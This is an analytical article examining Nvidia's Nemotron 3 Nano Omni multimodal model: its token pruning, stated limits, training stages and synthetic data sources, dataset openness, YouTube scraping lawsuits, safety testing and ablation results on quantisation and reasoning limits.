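The design also means that EVS helps Omni mainly by reducing how much the language model has to process before it can start its answer. EVS also shrinks the KV cache, which Bagrov and colleagues count among its benefits. This saves a lot of memory in a pure transformer, but in Omni, removing 32,768 tokens in the 512-frame example saves only about 100 MB per request.

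The model may struggle to use material even when it fits in memory. On RULER, a test of finding and combining facts in long texts, the base version of the text model scored 74.5 at 128K tokens, 71.7 at 256K and 54.2 at a million. Omni's context ends at 256K, before the steepest drop. But those scores come from text, and tokens from video or sound may be harder to search.

### Stated limits and claims of long understanding

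Nvidia counts long audio-video comprehension among Omni's strengths in the technical report but limits video to two minutes in the model card. Context length isn't the reason, since two minutes of video would take up only roughly 8% of the context. At two frames per second and 512×512 pixels, the video comes to about 15,400 visual tokens after Conv3D and EVS. The soundtrack adds 1,500, and labels like those in the 512-frame example would add about 4,500.

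The number of frames more likely sets the limit. Nvidia used at most 256 frames per video in supervised training. The model card recommends up to 256 frames at two per second for 720p video, or 128 at one per second for 1080p, and both settings cover 128 seconds. The card is inconsistent, however. Its limitations section allows only 128 frames at one per second, while its tuning advice for GPUs with 80 GB of memory goes up to 512 frames at two per second, or more than four minutes of video.

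Fitting an hour-long meeting into 256 frames leaves one frame every 14 seconds, which is enough to follow a slide presentation but would miss most mouse clicks. The claim that Omni comprehends long recordings rests on two benchmarks, WorldSense and DailyOmni, and the clips in DailyOmni last only 30 or 60 seconds. Those benchmarks don't establish that Omni can follow the events of an hour-long film.

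Nvidia warns that the model performs worse on audio when the microphone is distant or the noise is less than 10 decibels quieter than the speech. This affects one of the uses Nvidia suggests, verifying drive-through orders, where most recordings include engine and wind noise.

The model card rules out several other uses:

- **Other languages:** Nvidia supports speech only in English, although the speech data in training included other languages. It doesn't support translation either.
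- **Speaker separation:** Omni can transcribe a meeting, but Nvidia doesn't support attributing the words to particular speakers.
- **Streaming:** Users have to submit finished recordings. An agent that follows a live call would have to cut it into short files and send them one after another.
- **Matching times across sound and picture:** Nvidia excludes "temporal understanding (timestamps correlating audio and video)".

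The card's exclusion of matching times is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's other statements. The technical report presents interleaving as a way to reason about sound and pictures together over time, and in the launch announcement Nvidia promises that Omni connects what people said with what was on the screen. Nvidia may mean only that Omni can't reliably give the time at which a sound and an image coincide, but can still use their order. If so, "Which button did the customer mean?" would be a safer question about the support call than "At what second did the customer press it?" But Nvidia doesn't guarantee a correct answer to either, and a company that depends on the connection should test it on its own recordings.

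Nvidia also declares all audio other than speech out of scope, even though music and other non-speech sounds made up about 68% of the tokens in the main audio training stage. Nvidia reports that Omni scored 74.2 on music and 76.9 on other sounds in MMAU, a test of audio understanding, compared with 72.8 on speech. Omni can evidently process such audio to some degree, so the exclusion is better read as a limit on what Nvidia supports. A developer who wants to detect alarms or breaking glass would have to establish the model's reliability without Nvidia's backing.

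## How the model was trained, and how much of that is public

Omni's text model and two encoders already worked separately, so much of the training went into making them work together. Training began with seven stages of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. It continued with five steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its answers receive.

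### Seven supervised stages

In each stage, Nvidia trained some parts of the model and froze the weights of the others. The figures below come from Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*.

| Stage | Parts trained | Context (tokens) | Samples (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Vision projector | 16,384 | 9.35 | 15.5 | Captions, documents, questions about images |
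| 1 | All except audio | 16,384 | 86.3 | 214.8 | Images, silent video, text |
| 2 | Audio projector | 16,384 | 59.2 | 11.4 | Speech with transcripts |
| 3 | Audio encoder and projector | 16,384 | 242.0 | 100.5 | Speech, music, other sounds |
| 4 | All | 16,384 | 30.5 | 57.3 | All types together |
| 5 | All | 49,152 | 6.08 | 33.5 | Longer videos, video with sound, reasoning |
| 6 | All except audio | 262,144 | 0.62 | 34.0 | Long documents and text |

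Nvidia first trained each projector alone, because a new projector produces vectors that the language model can't use. If both were trained at once, the language model would adjust to this noise and could lose abilities it already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was 0.001 for the projectors alone and 20 times lower in stage 1, when Nvidia began training the language model too.

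Nvidia froze the language model again for stages 2 and 3, so training on 112 billion tokens of audio couldn't disturb what it had learned about images. The language model first learned from sound in stage 4. Nvidia doesn't report a run that trained on everything at once, so there is no measurement of how much this order helps.

Long inputs need more hardware per example, so in stage 6 Nvidia split each sequence into 16 parts and processed them on different GPUs. The stages ran on 32 to 128 machines, which normally have eight H100 GPUs each. Nvidia doesn't give the training time, so outsiders can't work out the cost.

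Only a small part of this training taught the model to combine sound and pictures, the ability on which Nvidia bases its argument against chaining separate models. Videos with soundtracks make up 1.6 billion tokens in stage 4 and 17.1 billion in stage 5, together 4% of the total.

Nvidia also used a chain of models to create this data. Qwen3-Omni described the sound and pictures in text, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which processes only text, wrote questions and answers from the descriptions. The questions could not cover anything the descriptions left out, so Omni may have had little training on the details a chain of models tends to lose.

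### Five steps of reinforcement learning

1. Preference optimisation works with answers collected in advance. Nvidia generated several answers to each question about an image and labelled them right or wrong. One training objective (Direct Preference Optimization) makes the right answer more likely relative to a wrong one. The other (Binary Classifier Optimization) treats each answer separately as good or bad.
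2. The first text step trains only the language model, on tasks Nvidia had already used for Nemotron 3 Nano and Super. Nvidia freezes the table of text-token vectors so that it doesn't drift between the text and multimodal steps.
3. The image step has about 74,000 prompts. They cover charts and documents (28,000), mathematics and science (19,000), games and puzzles (12,000), general questions (8,000) and click positions on screenshots (7,000).
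4. The omni step mixes about 120,000 prompts with images, video, sound and text. Some 17,600 of them come from videos with sound.
5. A second text step follows, presumably to restore any text ability that the image and omni steps had weakened.

In the image and omni steps, programs called verifiers score the model's answers by fixed rules. They check multiple-choice letters, match short text answers, test whether two mathematical expressions are equal, measure click positions and compare transcripts.

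In a clicking task, the model might have to give the coordinates of a form's submit button. The reward falls smoothly with distance from the target, so a near miss gets a higher reward than a click on the far side of the screen.

For a transcript, the reward is 1 minus the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a customer says "please cancel the order I placed on Monday" and the model writes "Sunday" instead of "Monday", one of eight words is wrong, so the error rate is 0.125 and the reward is 0.875. A weakness of this measure is that it counts every word equally, so the reward is high here even though the model got the most important word wrong.

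In the image step, part of the reward is for following a format of one block of reasoning and then one final answer. A response with extra answers still gets partial credit, so a correct answer with a formatting mistake doesn't score zero.

The training algorithm, an adapted version of Group Sequence Policy Optimization, compares 16 answers to the same prompt. The standard form subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answers get a value of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

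Nvidia therefore filtered prompts by difficulty. For the image step, it let the model try each prompt eight times and kept prompts with a pass rate below 0.8 (at most six correct answers), including those the model always failed. For the omni step, it kept prompts with pass rates between 0.1 and 0.9, or between 0.3 and 0.7 for questions about audio.

### Teaching the model not to answer

About 4,000 prompts in the omni step have no correct answer because the question doesn't fit the input, and the model is rewarded for declining to answer them. This matters when the model works as a perception sub-agent, because a planner that receives an invented button position will click on the wrong thing.

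Nvidia's developer guide *Training a VLM to Understand Long Documents* describes how the company made such prompts for documents. It took existing pairs of images and questions and swapped the images, which required no human labelling. In its development runs, these mismatches made up 5–7% of the answers the model trained on. The model invented fewer answers, as intended, and also became more accurate on questions that did have answers. Nvidia's best guess is that the mismatches forced the model to use the image instead of answering from the question alone.

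These prompts also made the model decline too often partway through training, which lowered overall accuracy before it recovered. The answer "Not answerable" is short and almost always the same, so it is easy to reinforce too strongly. A developer who fine-tunes Omni with similar prompts should track accuracy on answerable questions separately, because a model's score on unanswerable ones can rise just because it declines more.

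### Training data from rival models

Much of the training text came from other companies' models. Nvidia's model card counts 41.5 million synthetic samples and itemises about 23 million of them, with the models used for each dataset. Together with the technical report, it shows what each model contributed:

| Model | Developer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | Captions, questions, answers and reasoning for images and documents |
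| Qwen3-Omni | Alibaba | Descriptions of sound and video |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Questions and answers based on transcripts and descriptions |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Moonshot | Reasoning, and 879,000 samples from the computer-use dataset AgentNet |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Zhipu | Reasoning about images, including 126,000 samples in one dataset |
| DeepSeek-OCR | DeepSeek | Text read from page images |

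All of these have open weights. Nvidia used closed models from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and Google (Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemini 3 Pro) mainly to filter out poor samples. Filtering affects which examples a model learns from but doesn't supply text for it to imitate. The distinction is sensitive because, as The Decoder notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have accused Chinese laboratories of copying their models' abilities by training on the models' outputs.

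Nvidia's documents don't always make clear which models generated training data and which only filtered it. Two entries in the model card list GPT-4o mini without saying that it only filtered data. Nvidia's August 2026 summary of its training content for the EU lists Gemini 3 among the models that generated synthetic data for the Nemotron 3 and 3.5 families. Because that summary covers several models, Gemini may have generated data for a model other than Nano Omni.

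Training Omni on the output of rival models also passes on their mistakes, unless a filter removes them. One of those models is Qwen3-Omni, which Omni is compared with on accuracy.

### The 11.4 million document questions

The best-documented synthetic data is a set of 11.4 million questions and answers about documents, totaling about 45 billion tokens. Nvidia started from PDFs found on the web, financial filings, scientific papers and technical manuals. It then improved its method over several months, guided by how well an early version of Omni scored on MMLongBench-Doc, a test of answering questions about long PDFs.

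| Change to the training | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Early version of Omni | 26.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b writes questions from page transcripts | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-VL writes questions from page images | 37.0% |
| A reasoning version of Qwen3-VL answers, with rewritten prompts | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.5 writes questions about whole documents | 53.2% |
| Better-structured reasoning and stricter filtering | 55.7% |
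| Reinforcement learning | 59.0% |

Transcripts were a poor starting point because they lose the layout of charts and diagrams. When Nvidia switched to page images, it first used a small model to sort about 8.2 million pages, and 72% contained nothing worth asking a visual question about. Skipping those pages greatly reduced the larger model's processing. Nvidia also stopped requiring answers in JSON because the model reasoned about the format instead of the document.

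The largest gain came after Nvidia gave the question writer every page of a document at once. Previously, it used windows of two to eight pages, which are too short for questions such as how many appendices a report has. But Nvidia usually changed several things between rows, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one change. These were also experimental versions, and the released model, trained on a broader mixture, scores 57.5%.

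The starting point is less clear than Nvidia suggests. The guide says the early model answered "Unanswerable" to almost everything. Such a model would do very well on unanswerable questions and fail nearly all the others, but in the guide's results the early model scored 25% on unanswerable questions and 36% on questions about a single page.

In the last supervised round, a model from a different family judged a sample of the questions and answers, and Nvidia dropped about 10% of them. Correctness had the most weight in the judge's score (35%), followed by usefulness for training (30%). Nvidia doesn't name the judge.

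### Two totals that don't match

Nvidia's technical report puts the training data at 466.9 billion tokens, while the model card puts it at about 717 billion. The first figure is the total for the seven supervised stages. It includes repeated samples and prompt tokens, which the model processes but doesn't learn to predict. The second is an estimate for 1,395 dataset entries, grouped by type of input. Nvidia doesn't say whether it includes repeats or reinforcement learning data.

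Repeated data can't explain the gap, because the card lists more tokens but fewer samples (354.6 million against 434.1 million). The card isn't simply a broader count either, since it lists less than 1 billion tokens of pure text, while stage 4 alone used 3.5 billion.

More than half of the difference is in video with sound, which accounts for 152.5 billion tokens in the card but only 18.7 billion in the report's stages. The sources don't establish why the figures differ, but the card may describe data that Nvidia prepared but didn't use, or an earlier version of the training plan. The card lists sequence lengths of 32,000, 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, and only the last matches the report.

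The report's total is the better measure of the training, because Nvidia breaks it down by stage and the stage figures add up to it. The Decoder attributes the 717 billion tokens to the seven stages, but the report's figures contradict this. Neither total includes the text previously used to train the underlying language model.

### How open is it?

Nvidia promises "fully open weights, datasets, and recipes" in its technical blog post, but it has released only "portions" of the training data and code, as it states in the technical report.

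The weights are fully available, but the released dataset, Nemotron-Image-Training-v3, has only about 6.9 million samples. That is about 2% of the 354.6 million training samples listed in the model card, or 10% of the 70.1 million that include images. Nvidia lists no comparable release of Omni's audio or video data.

The blog post makes the release look much larger than it is. Under the heading "Open datasets", it mentions about 127 billion tokens for training the adapters and encoders and about 124 million examples for later training. These are the sizes of the training stages, which total 127.4 billion tokens for stages 0, 2 and 3 and 123.5 million samples for the other four. A reader could easily conclude that Nvidia had released 124 million examples, 18 times the actual number.

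Some of the remaining data is available elsewhere. The model card names the video collection MiraData and LAION-DISCO-12M, a public list of links to music on YouTube. But based on the card's percentages, Nvidia classes about 290 million samples as private. It names two of the private datasets, Granary and SIFT-50M, which make up 16% of those samples.

Nvidia's data release is small, but the company has also published training code, a guide to the reinforcement learning and examples of its data pipelines. *Long-Document SDG* describes nine scripts for generating questions about documents, which cover the process from preparing the PDFs to judging the results. A company could use them to create fine-tuning data from its own contracts, if it has the hardware to run question-writing models with up to 397 billion parameters.

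The blog post also says that developers can reproduce the training. They can repeat the method using the learning rates, batch sizes and data mixtures in the report. The weights and part of the code are public, but most of the data isn't, so developers can't reproduce Omni itself or search the full training set for test questions.

### Videos from YouTube

The model card lists two datasets named after YouTube. One has 2.06 million samples of video without sound, and the other has 1.16 million with sound. Their token counts, 15.39 billion and 18.73 billion, equal the totals for the corresponding video categories that the technical report gives for training stages 4 and 5. Nvidia therefore seems to class all the video in those two stages as YouTube data, including everything that taught the model to connect sound with pictures.

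The EU summary lists youtube.com and github.com as the most relevant sites that Nvidia or others crawled for the Nemotron 3 and 3.5 families, and attributes all the video and audio data to Omni. Nvidia also reports licensing some data commercially, including video and audio, but doesn't specify how much.

EU law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rights holder has not opted out. Nvidia says it respected opt-outs by following robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may collect from a website, where its instructions validly reserved rights. It says it also filtered out data that rights holders had marked with "actionable metadata identifiers".

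This gives YouTube creators little control. YouTube writes its own robots.txt file, so creators can't change it. Nvidia doesn't explain which metadata would have worked instead. Nvidia also hasn't signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which includes commitments on opt-outs.

Creators' lawsuits against Nvidia over YouTube concern a different model, Cosmos, which generates video. Ted Entertainment, the company behind the channel h3h3 Productions, and two golf channels accuse Nvidia in their *Class Action Complaint* (2025) of evading YouTube's protections to download millions of videos. They allege that Nvidia used virtual machines with changing IP addresses to avoid being blocked. Their claim rests on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that prohibits bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works. The complaint, filed five months before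 Omni's release, names three video datasets, none of which appears by name in Omni's model card.

Nvidia asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the law doesn't prohibit bypassing measures that only prevent copying (Kim, 2026, *Nvidia Says YouTubers' AI Scraping Suit Undermines Fair Use*). *Nvidia Faces New Class Action Over AI YouTube Scraping* (Weld, 2026) reports another suit over Cosmos.

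The first case was still pending in October 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Lawsuit against Apple over scraping YouTube videos to go ahead*. By then, judges had allowed similar claims against Snap, ByteDance and Apple to proceed, without deciding whether those companies had broken the law. In the Apple case, the judge rejected the argument that downloading public videos doesn't bypass anything. If the creators win against Nvidia, others could try the same claim over Omni's data. Their chances would depend on how Nvidia obtained the videos, which it hasn't disclosed.

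### Safety tests

Nvidia scanned its image datasets for known child sexual abuse material and used two safety models to remove other harmful samples. It also trained Omni on examples of safe behaviour, but these make up only about 0.01% of the tokens in the supervised stages. The examples whose type Nvidia describes are text and images.

According to the model card, Nvidia tested the model's safety with Aegis (prompts in 13 categories of harmful content), Garak (a program that probes language models for weaknesses), and RTVLM and VLGuard (two tests for models that process images). Nvidia also used its own tests on child safety and dehumanisation, and checked whether the model refuses harmless requests.

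The card gives pass thresholds only for Aegis. A model must score at least 95% overall and have no failures in the category for sexual content involving minors. Nvidia also reviews every answer about suicide and self-harm, and runs its safety tests with reasoning on and off.

Nvidia publishes no scores for these tests, so users can't tell a narrow pass from a perfect one. A model could presumably fail 1 in 20 Aegis prompts and still pass. The technical report does include one relevant result, a score of 100 on AdvBench, the part of VoiceBench that tests responses to harmful spoken requests. But Nvidia doesn't report how often Omni follows instructions planted in a screenshot or recording, an obvious risk for a model that reads unfamiliar web pages for an agent.

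The card is also inconsistent about bias. Nvidia says in one place that it tested the model for comparable results across nine characteristics, including age, disability and ethnicity, but in another that it didn't measure bias separately by characteristic for this release. A company that wants to use Omni on customer calls should run its own tests with the accents and groups it serves, especially since Nvidia warns of possible problems with some non-native speakers of English.

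## Nvidia's experiments that change one component at a time

On Video-MME, a test of questions about videos, Omni scores 70.8 with reasoning off, and its predecessor scored 66.0. The two models differ in their language models, vision encoders, video input steps and training data, and any of these could account for the 4.8-point difference. An ablation changes one component and keeps everything else the same, so any difference in the results comes from that component or from chance.

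Several of Nvidia's ablations also cover settings that users choose, such as the pruning rate, the number format and the limit on reasoning.

### Conv3D and EVS

In *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, Nvidia tests every combination of Conv3D, which fuses pairs of video frames, and EVS, which drops tokens that barely change. It measured accuracy on four benchmarks (DailyOmni, LongVideoBench, Video-MME and WorldSense), using 128 and then 256 frames per video. Each score is the average of three runs with reasoning off, and EVS dropped half of the visual tokens (*q* = 0.5). Nvidia measured the time to first token separately, on a synthetic video of 512 frames, with one request at a time. These are the results in BF16:

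| Conv3D | EVS | Average accuracy, 128 frames | Average accuracy, 256 frames | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 66.23 | 66.72 | 7,969 ms |
| Off | On | 66.21 | 66.92 | 6,452 ms |
| On | Off | 66.06 | 66.64 | 5,984 ms |
| On | On | 65.78 | 66.32 | 5,313 ms |

Together, the two steps cut the delay by a third and lowered accuracy by about half a point. Chance may explain part of that loss, since EVS alone appeared to raise accuracy by 0.2 points at 256 frames even though it only removes information. Nvidia doesn't publish the spread of the three runs. The loss was largest on DailyOmni, at 1.0 to 1.2 points, or 12 to 15 of its 1,197 questions.

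Comparing equal numbers of frames understates the benefit of Conv3D, because users can process more frames with the tokens it saves. At the same resolution, 256 frames with Conv3D produce as many visual tokens as 128 frames without it, and the average score rises from 66.23 to 66.64. Scores on LongVideoBench and Video-MME rise by 1.0 and 1.6 points, while scores on the other two benchmarks fall by about half a point each.

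The time savings from Conv3D and EVS overlap. EVS saved 1,517 ms alone but only 671 ms when Conv3D was already on, because Conv3D had left half as many tokens to prune. In both cases EVS saved 20 to 23 ms per thousand tokens removed. Conv3D alone removed as many tokens as EVS alone but saved 468 ms more, presumably because it also halves the vision encoder's work.

These figures don't support a comment in Nvidia's model card that a pruning rate of 0.5 "halves video-prefill VRAM/TTFT". With Conv3D on, as in the released model, EVS reduced the total delay by 11%. The comment may refer only to the language model's share of the delay. When Bagrov and colleagues pruned half the tokens in a model based on Qwen 2.5 7B, that share fell from 189 to 95 ms, but the total fell only from 314 to 222 ms.

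The evidence on Conv3D is weaker than that on EVS. EVS is a runtime setting, so Nvidia could run the same weights with and without it. Conv3D is part of the trained network, and Nvidia doesn't explain how it ran the model without it. If Nvidia trained a second model, chance differences in training could affect the scores. If Nvidia ran the released model in a mode that model wasn't trained for, the baseline was probably too weak, which would mean Conv3D lowers accuracy by more than Nvidia measured.

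### How many tokens EVS can drop

Nvidia then kept Conv3D on and varied the pruning rate:

| Pruning rate *q* | Average, 128 frames | Average, 256 frames | LongVideoBench, 256 frames | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No EVS | 66.06 | 66.64 | 67.20 | 5,984 ms |
| 0.5 | 65.78 | 66.32 | 66.60 | 5,313 ms |
| 0.6 | 65.74 | 66.56 | 66.50 | 5,173 ms |
| 0.7 | 65.41 | 65.82 | 65.40 | 5,124 ms |
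| 0.8 | 64.87 | 65.47 | 64.80 | 5,182 ms |
| 0.9 | 62.85 | 63.47 | 61.00 | 4,883 ms |
| 0.95 | 60.29 | 61.36 | 57.90 | 4,804 ms |

Nvidia describes accuracy as essentially flat up to a pruning rate of 0.7. That is fair for the averages, which fall by less than a point, but the LongVideoBench score at 256 frames falls by 1.8 points. At 0.95, the LongVideoBench score is down 9.3 points, while the WorldSense score is down only 2.5. An application that searches long recordings for brief details should probably use a low pruning rate.

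There is little reason to go far above the rate of 0.5 in Nvidia's launch command. Raising it to 0.7 saves another 189 ms but lowers the score by about half a point. At 0.95, only about 3,300 of the synthetic video's 65,536 visual tokens remain, but the user still waits 4.8 seconds. Most of that wait must come from work that EVS doesn't reduce, such as preparing the frames and running the vision encoder.

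EVS sped up Omni's predecessor much more. In *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL*, dropping half the tokens reduced the delay from 4,131 to 2,699 ms, or 35%, with no loss of accuracy on LongVideoBench or Video-MME. The predecessor's dense language model does more arithmetic per token, so each dropped token saves more time. The tests also used different hardware and different numbers of frames, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

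Conv3D halves Omni's tokens before pruning, so the fairer comparison is between Omni at a pruning rate of 0.8 and its predecessor at 0.9, where each keeps a tenth of its original tokens. At 128 frames and those rates, Omni lost 2.0 points on LongVideoBench and the predecessor lost 2.9. Omni lost 6.5 points when its pruning rate was also 0.9.

The small losses (up to 0.7) don't prove that EVS selects the right tokens, because the benchmarks may require few of them. Dropping the same number of tokens at random would test this, but Nvidia reports no such test for Omni. Bagrov and colleagues ran one on their Qwen-based model with 75% of tokens removed. On Video-MME, random dropping beat EVS at every number of frames tested (66.0 against 65.3 at 128 frames). EVS did better on MVBench, another video test, with 69.0 against 65.3 at 32 frames. Video-MME, one of the four benchmarks in the Omni experiment,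 is therefore poor evidence that EVS selects well.

Further training could make heavier pruning practical. Bagrov and colleagues briefly trained their model with pruning rates that varied at random. At a rate of 0.9, this reduced the relative loss on Video-MME from 13.7% to 6.5%. Nvidia describes EVS in Omni only as a runtime feature and mentions no such training.

In *Unified Spatio-Temporal Token Scoring for Efficient Video VLMs*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small module to choose which tokens to drop. Dropping half of them lowered performance by an average of 0.7% across 13 video tasks. At the same rate, EVS lowered Omni's score by only about 0.3 points, though on different benchmarks. The learned module also prunes inside the vision encoder, so it could shorten encoding time, which EVS does not.

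### Accuracy in FP8 and NVFP4

The names of the smaller checkpoints describe only some of their layers. Nvidia stores the parts as follows:

| Part | FP8 checkpoint | NVFP4 checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | FP8 | NVFP4 |
| Shared experts, Mamba-2 projections, attention output | FP8 | FP8 |
| Other linear layers in attention | FP8 | BF16 |
| Router and final output layer | BF16 | BF16 |
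| Encoders and their projectors | BF16 | BF16 |
| KV cache | FP8 | FP8 |
| Total size (BF16: 61.5 GB) | 32.8 GB | 20.9 GB |

Compressing the routed experts saves the most memory because they hold over 90% of the language model's parameters. NVFP4 uses 4 bits for each weight and an 8-bit scale for each group of 16 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight in total. Nvidia gives an average of 4.98 bits per weight for the checkpoint, but this evidently covers only the language model, since the whole file works out to about 5.4 bits per weight.

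The average score on 11 image, video and audio benchmarks fell from 60.58 in BF16 to 60.21 in FP8 and 60.18 in NVFP4. The largest drop, more than 1.5 points in both FP8 and NVFP4, was in reading Chinese text in images. Both formats gained more than a point on CV-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. Speech recognition hardly changed, with word error rates on short recordings of 5.95% in BF16, 5.97% in FP8 and 5.95% in NVFP4. NVFP4 scored almost as well as FP8 on these tests, and it also raises throughput.

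Nvidia says it evaluated 25 benchmarks and found a median loss below 1%, but it lists results for only 13, none of which tests text alone or operating software on a screen. According to Nvidia's page for the hosted model, the comparison was run with reasoning off. Reasoning is on by default, and small rounding errors could matter more over thousands of tokens of reasoning. The smaller versions also use an FP8 cache, so the comparison changes the stored weights and the cache at the same time.

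Nvidia's *Enable NVFP4 Inference for Nemotron with Quantization-Aware Distillation* reports that small models can lose noticeable accuracy when a developer simply rounds their weights. Nvidia therefore trained the NVFP4 version of the earlier, text-only Nemotron 3 Nano to reproduce the output probabilities of the BF16 version.

The method also worked on Omni's predecessor. Rounding alone reduced its score on DocVQA, a test of questions about documents, from 94.2 to 92.4, and distillation brought it back to 94.0. Nvidia doesn't mention this step for Omni, and keeping the more sensitive layers at higher precision may have made it unnecessary.

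### Conflicting results on DailyOmni

Nvidia's own results disagree about how much accuracy NVFP4 costs. The company also ran the Conv3D and EVS experiment in NVFP4, which gives eight comparisons with BF16 for each benchmark (four combinations, each at two numbers of frames). The losses there are very different from those in the test of number formats:

| Benchmark | NVFP4 loss in the Conv3D and EVS experiment | NVFP4 loss in the number format test |
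|---|---|---|
| DailyOmni | 2.6 to 4.0 points | 0.3 points |
| WorldSense | 1.5 to 2.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Video-MME | between a gain of 0.8 and a loss of 0.5 | 1.2 points |
| LongVideoBench | 0.1 to 1.0 points | not listed |

Nvidia gives no reason for the disagreement. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because NVFP4 lost at least 2.6 points on DailyOmni in all eight comparisons, each based on three runs. Reasoning was off in both experiments, and their BF16 scores were similar (73.5 to 74.8 in one and 74.5 in the other), so the disagreement comes from the NVFP4 runs.

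The large losses are on DailyOmni and WorldSense, the two benchmarks designed to test sound and pictures together. But NVFP4 did almost as well as BF16 on audio alone, losing 0.3 points on the audio test MMAU and nothing on speech recognition. For the video experiment, Nvidia may have used an earlier NVFP4 checkpoint or run the model with software that handled soundtracks differently.

The page for the hosted model repeats only the smaller loss. A company planning to run Omni in NVFP4 on videos with sound should allow for a loss of about 3 points until it has tested its own recordings. FP8 may be safer, but Nvidia didn't include it in the Conv3D and EVS experiment.

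### A limit on reasoning

Nvidia also tested whether limiting the chain of thought improves answers. Without a limit, the model's reasoning and answer shared 16,384 tokens with no fixed split. With the limit, the model had about 13,000 tokens for reasoning plus a grace period of 1,024, which reserved roughly 2,000 tokens for the answer.

| Benchmark | Without limit | With limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
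| MathVista-Mini (mathematics with images) | 80.3 | 82.8 | +2.5 |
| MMLongBench-Doc (long documents) | 54.5 | 56.8 | +2.3 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 95.3 | 95.2 | −0.1 |
| CharXiv (charts) | 61.8 | 64.0 | +2.2 |
| RefCOCO (locating objects) | 90.4 | 90.6 | +0.2 |
| Video-MME (video) | 67.5 | 70.3 | +2.8 |

Nvidia suggests that the limit stops reasoning that has started repeating itself or is needlessly long for an easy question. Nvidia didn't test this explanation, which appears in the same words in its report on the previous model.

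Loops are a plausible cause, since *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that Nvidia filtered repetitive reasoning out of the text model's training data. But the limit would help even if the reasoning were sound. A model that is still reasoning when it runs out of tokens never gives a final answer. The limit forces it to give one, and on multiple-choice questions even a guess is sometimes right.

The limit affects only responses whose reasoning runs past about 13,000 tokens, so unless the 2.5-point gain on MathVista-Mini was partly due to chance, at least 2.5% of the responses were that long. Nvidia could test its explanation by counting how many of those responses contained loops and how many were still making progress.

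Nvidia had also trained the text model to answer after incomplete reasoning by cutting the reasoning short in 3% of the training samples and keeping the original answers. A model without that training might benefit less from a limit on reasoning.

For video, the limit mostly reverses a drop in score caused by reasoning. Omni scores 70.8 on Video-MME with reasoning off. Turning reasoning on lowers the score by 3.3 points without a limit and by half a point with one. Elsewhere in the technical report, however, Nvidia gives a score of 72.2 with reasoning on and doesn't explain the difference.

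Nvidia tried only one limit, so the experiment doesn't establish the best value. Nvidia's recommended settings reserve about 3,000 tokens for the answer, so they should give a similar benefit, but it publishes no comparison for them.

### Text skills after learning to see and hear

Training a language model on images and sound can damage its ability to work with text. Nvidia compared Omni with the text-only Nemotron 3 Nano on eight text benchmarks:

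| Benchmark | Text model | Omni | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 78.3 | 77.3 | −1.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 73.0 | 72.2 | −0.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.3 | 63.2 | −5.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.1 | 82.1 | −7.0 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 33.3 | 32.0 | −1.3 |
| TauBench V2 Telecom (customer service with tools) | 42.2 | 42.7 | +0.5 |
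| IFBench (following instructions) | 71.5 | 74.2 | +2.7 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 35.9 | 41.0 | +5.1 |

Nvidia concludes that Omni retains the text model's reasoning performance. This holds for knowledge and science questions but not for competition mathematics, where Omni solves about two fewer of the 30 problems. Nvidia averaged eight runs of that test, so the loss is probably real. Nvidia ran LiveCodeBench, SciCode, IFBench and TauBench only once on Omni, so the smallest changes on those tests mean little.

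Part of the 5-point loss in programming may also come from a difference in the test questions. The text model's scores match those in its own December 2025 report, so Nvidia apparently reused them. That report lists the programming test as LiveCodeBench version 6, but the Omni report lists it as version 5. If Omni was tested on version 5, the two models answered different sets of questions.

These losses matter little for a perception sub-agent because another model does the planning and programming. A developer who wants one small model for everything may prefer to keep the text model for code and mathematics.

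This comparison is also less controlled than the others, because Omni received more text training and two rounds of reinforcement learning on text, along with the images and sound. Training on long documents may explain the gain on AA-LCR, and the reinforcement learning may explain the gain on IFBench. To isolate the effect of the images and sound, Nvidia would have to give a copy of the text model the same additional text training without them.

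The report on the predecessor is more informative because Nvidia tested that model's text skills after every supervised stage. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 70.0 to 50.9 after the first full round of training on images and text. Adding more code examples to that round didn't help. A later stage devoted to code raised the score from 55.0 to 69.8. On RULER, which tests long texts, the score fell from 77.9 to 8.8 and recovered to 72.1 only after training on longer inputs. Training on images can therefore greatly reduce text skills, though later stages mostly restore them. Omni had no supervised stage devoted to code, which may be why its programming score didn't recover fully.

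### Changes Nvidia didn't isolate

Nvidia published no separate tests of most of the changes between Omni and its predecessor. It replaced the language model and the vision encoder, expanded the training data, and changed the order of training, all at once. On ScreenSpot, which tests whether a model can find a given element in a screenshot, the score rose from 39.4 to 90.3 with reasoning off. New training data for graphical interfaces is the most likely cause, but the published results don't isolate its effect.

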